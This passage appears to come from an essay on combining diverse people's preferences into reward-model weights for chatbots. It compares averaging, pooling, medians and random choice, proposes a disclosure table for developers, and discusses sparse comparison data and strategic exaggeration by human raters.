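*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that an algorithm with a single set of scores always chooses the higher-scoring patient, although the participants' preferences varied greatly. Noothigattu and colleagues say the method does not explicitly aggregate preferences. Freedman and colleagues themselves call it "a specific way to aggregate" moral judgments. Both descriptions are accurate, because the fit combines people's preferences without a stated rule for doing so.

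Wojtowicz and colleagues recently fitted separate weights for each of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, then tested several ways of merging the weights. Averaging, pooling and following a random person's weights all left some people worse off than random choice would. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and protecting a small number of people accounted for most of the drop. The weights applied to 15 features taken from a language model's numerical representation of the text, not from a grader's answers about propositions.

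The same approach would work with a rubric and would take little compute. A grader's probabilities don't depend on who the rater is, so the grader only has to run once per response. Scoring that response with a thousand people's weights then takes a thousand short sums.

### What a developer could publish

The food charity's system is a useful precedent for disclosure. Participants saw graphs of each group's average weights next to their own. The staff member who assigns a donation sees each recipient's vote score, the highest possible score, and each group's average ranking of that recipient.

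A developer of a rule-based reward could publish a similar record for every feature. In this example, the warning figures come from the two-group case and the others are invented:

| Feature | Range of grader's scores | Pooled weight | Group A | Group B | Pooled sign changes if A's share falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a warning | 0 to 1 | +0.36 | +1.39 | −2.20 | 57% |
| Contains judgmental language | 0.05 to 0.90 | −2.0 | −2.1 | −1.8 | Never |

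The range shows how far each feature can move the reward. The group columns show that everyone dislikes judgmental language but that the weight on warnings is a compromise. The last column shows the threshold at which different recruitment would have reversed that weight. The threshold depends on the merging rule and is 57% for pooling, 61% for the average over people and 50% for the median.

The record should also specify who or what ranked the comparisons, how many came from each group, and which base reward model the developer used. It should include margins of error, because a weight can change sign by chance when features overlap, and a difference between two groups' weights may not reflect a real difference in preferences. The developer can estimate these margins by refitting the weights many times on random samples of the comparisons. If the developer uses sign constraints, the record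 should also include the unconstrained weights, since a constraint could set a group's weight to zero and hide that the group had the opposite preference.

For the rewards that Mu and colleagues describe, OpenAI could publish everything except the group columns, which it couldn't fill in because written rules ranked the comparisons. If two policy teams disagreed about whether a refusal should mention the law, OpenAI could also fit the weights under each version of the rule and publish both sets side by side.

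### Too few comparisons per person

The Moral Machine data contain about 14 comparisons per person, too few to determine 23 weights or to estimate even one precisely. If someone prefers warnings 80% of the time, 14 comparisons whose options differ only in the warning give a weight of 1.39 with a standard error of about 0.67, and 100 comparisons reduce the standard error to 0.25. If someone picks the warning all 14 times, no finite weight fits best, so the developer has to add a penalty such as weight decay.

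Noothigattu and colleagues measured the problem in a simulation with ten features and 20 people. The fitted models led to the correct group decision 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per person and 92.4% with 100. It may be realistic to ask a few dozen committed people for 100 comparisons each, as the food charity did with some of its participants, but probably not a million website visitors.

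Fitting groups instead of individuals needs far less data from each person. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used one model per country for the Moral Machine data, then combined the models' preferences with voting rules. But someone has to choose the groups, and disagreement within a country disappears, as it does in a pooled fit.

Another solution is to assume that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's fit also uses other people's answers. Noothigattu and colleagues report that this predicted Moral Machine choices more accurately. It also moves the estimated weights of people who have made few comparisons towards the average, so someone with unusual preferences will look more typical than they are until they have made many comparisons.

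### Strategic answers

Averaging people's weights rewards those who exaggerate. Suppose the members of group B, who really reject warnings in 90% of pairs, start rejecting them in 99%. Their fitted weight falls from −2.20 to −4.60, and the average over people moves from +0.31 to −0.41, so a group with 30% of the raters has reversed the result by exaggerating. The pooled weight falls only from +0.36 to +0.25, and the median doesn't change.

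A developer can limit exaggeration by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but people can still misreport how they trade one feature against another. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always cancel out whatever the minority reports. When the groups are close in size and want nearly opposite things, no stable outcome exists, because one group can always gain by changing its answers again. The majority wins every dispute in any outcome that is stable. Taking the median of each weight protects against manipulation by individuals, but not by groups acting together. With two internally uniform groups, the median also gives the majority every dispute, even when everyone is honest.

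Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by lying if the developer follows a randomly chosen person, or holds a separate vote on each request under a rule where extra support for a response never counts against it. With the random choice, a 30% minority gets its way in 30% of disputes on average, but two users who ask the same question may get answers that reflect opposite preferences. Choosing a person at random can also serve people badly overall if a small group cares intensely about something that the majority only mildly opposes.

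Raters who work for a developer may have little reason to manipulate the weights, and a pooled fit can also be manipulated. But if the developer announces the merging rule in advance, anyone who wants to manipulate the weights can see how to do it, so a developer who expects manipulation should avoid a plain average.

### Weights that people can't compare

Averaging treats everyone's weights as amounts of the same thing, but a large weight, such as group B's −2.20, may reflect consistent choices more than strong feelings. Discussing the kidney study, Noothigattu and colleagues similarly argue that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

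One response is to scale everyone's weights to the same size. In the example, group A's weight becomes +1, group B's becomes −1, and the average is +0.40. But this assumes that everyone cares equally. A Borda vote doesn't need comparable weights because it uses only each person's ranking, but it assumes that the gap between first and second place matters as much as the gap between ninth and tenth.

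Freedman and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using the scores only to break ties between solutions with the same number of transplants. In their simulations, replacing the fitted scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order made almost no difference to who received a kidney. A chatbot developer can't rely on this, because reinforcement learning responds to the distances between rewards as well as their order. Pooling doesn't avoid the problem either, since a group that answers more consistently moves the pooled weight further.
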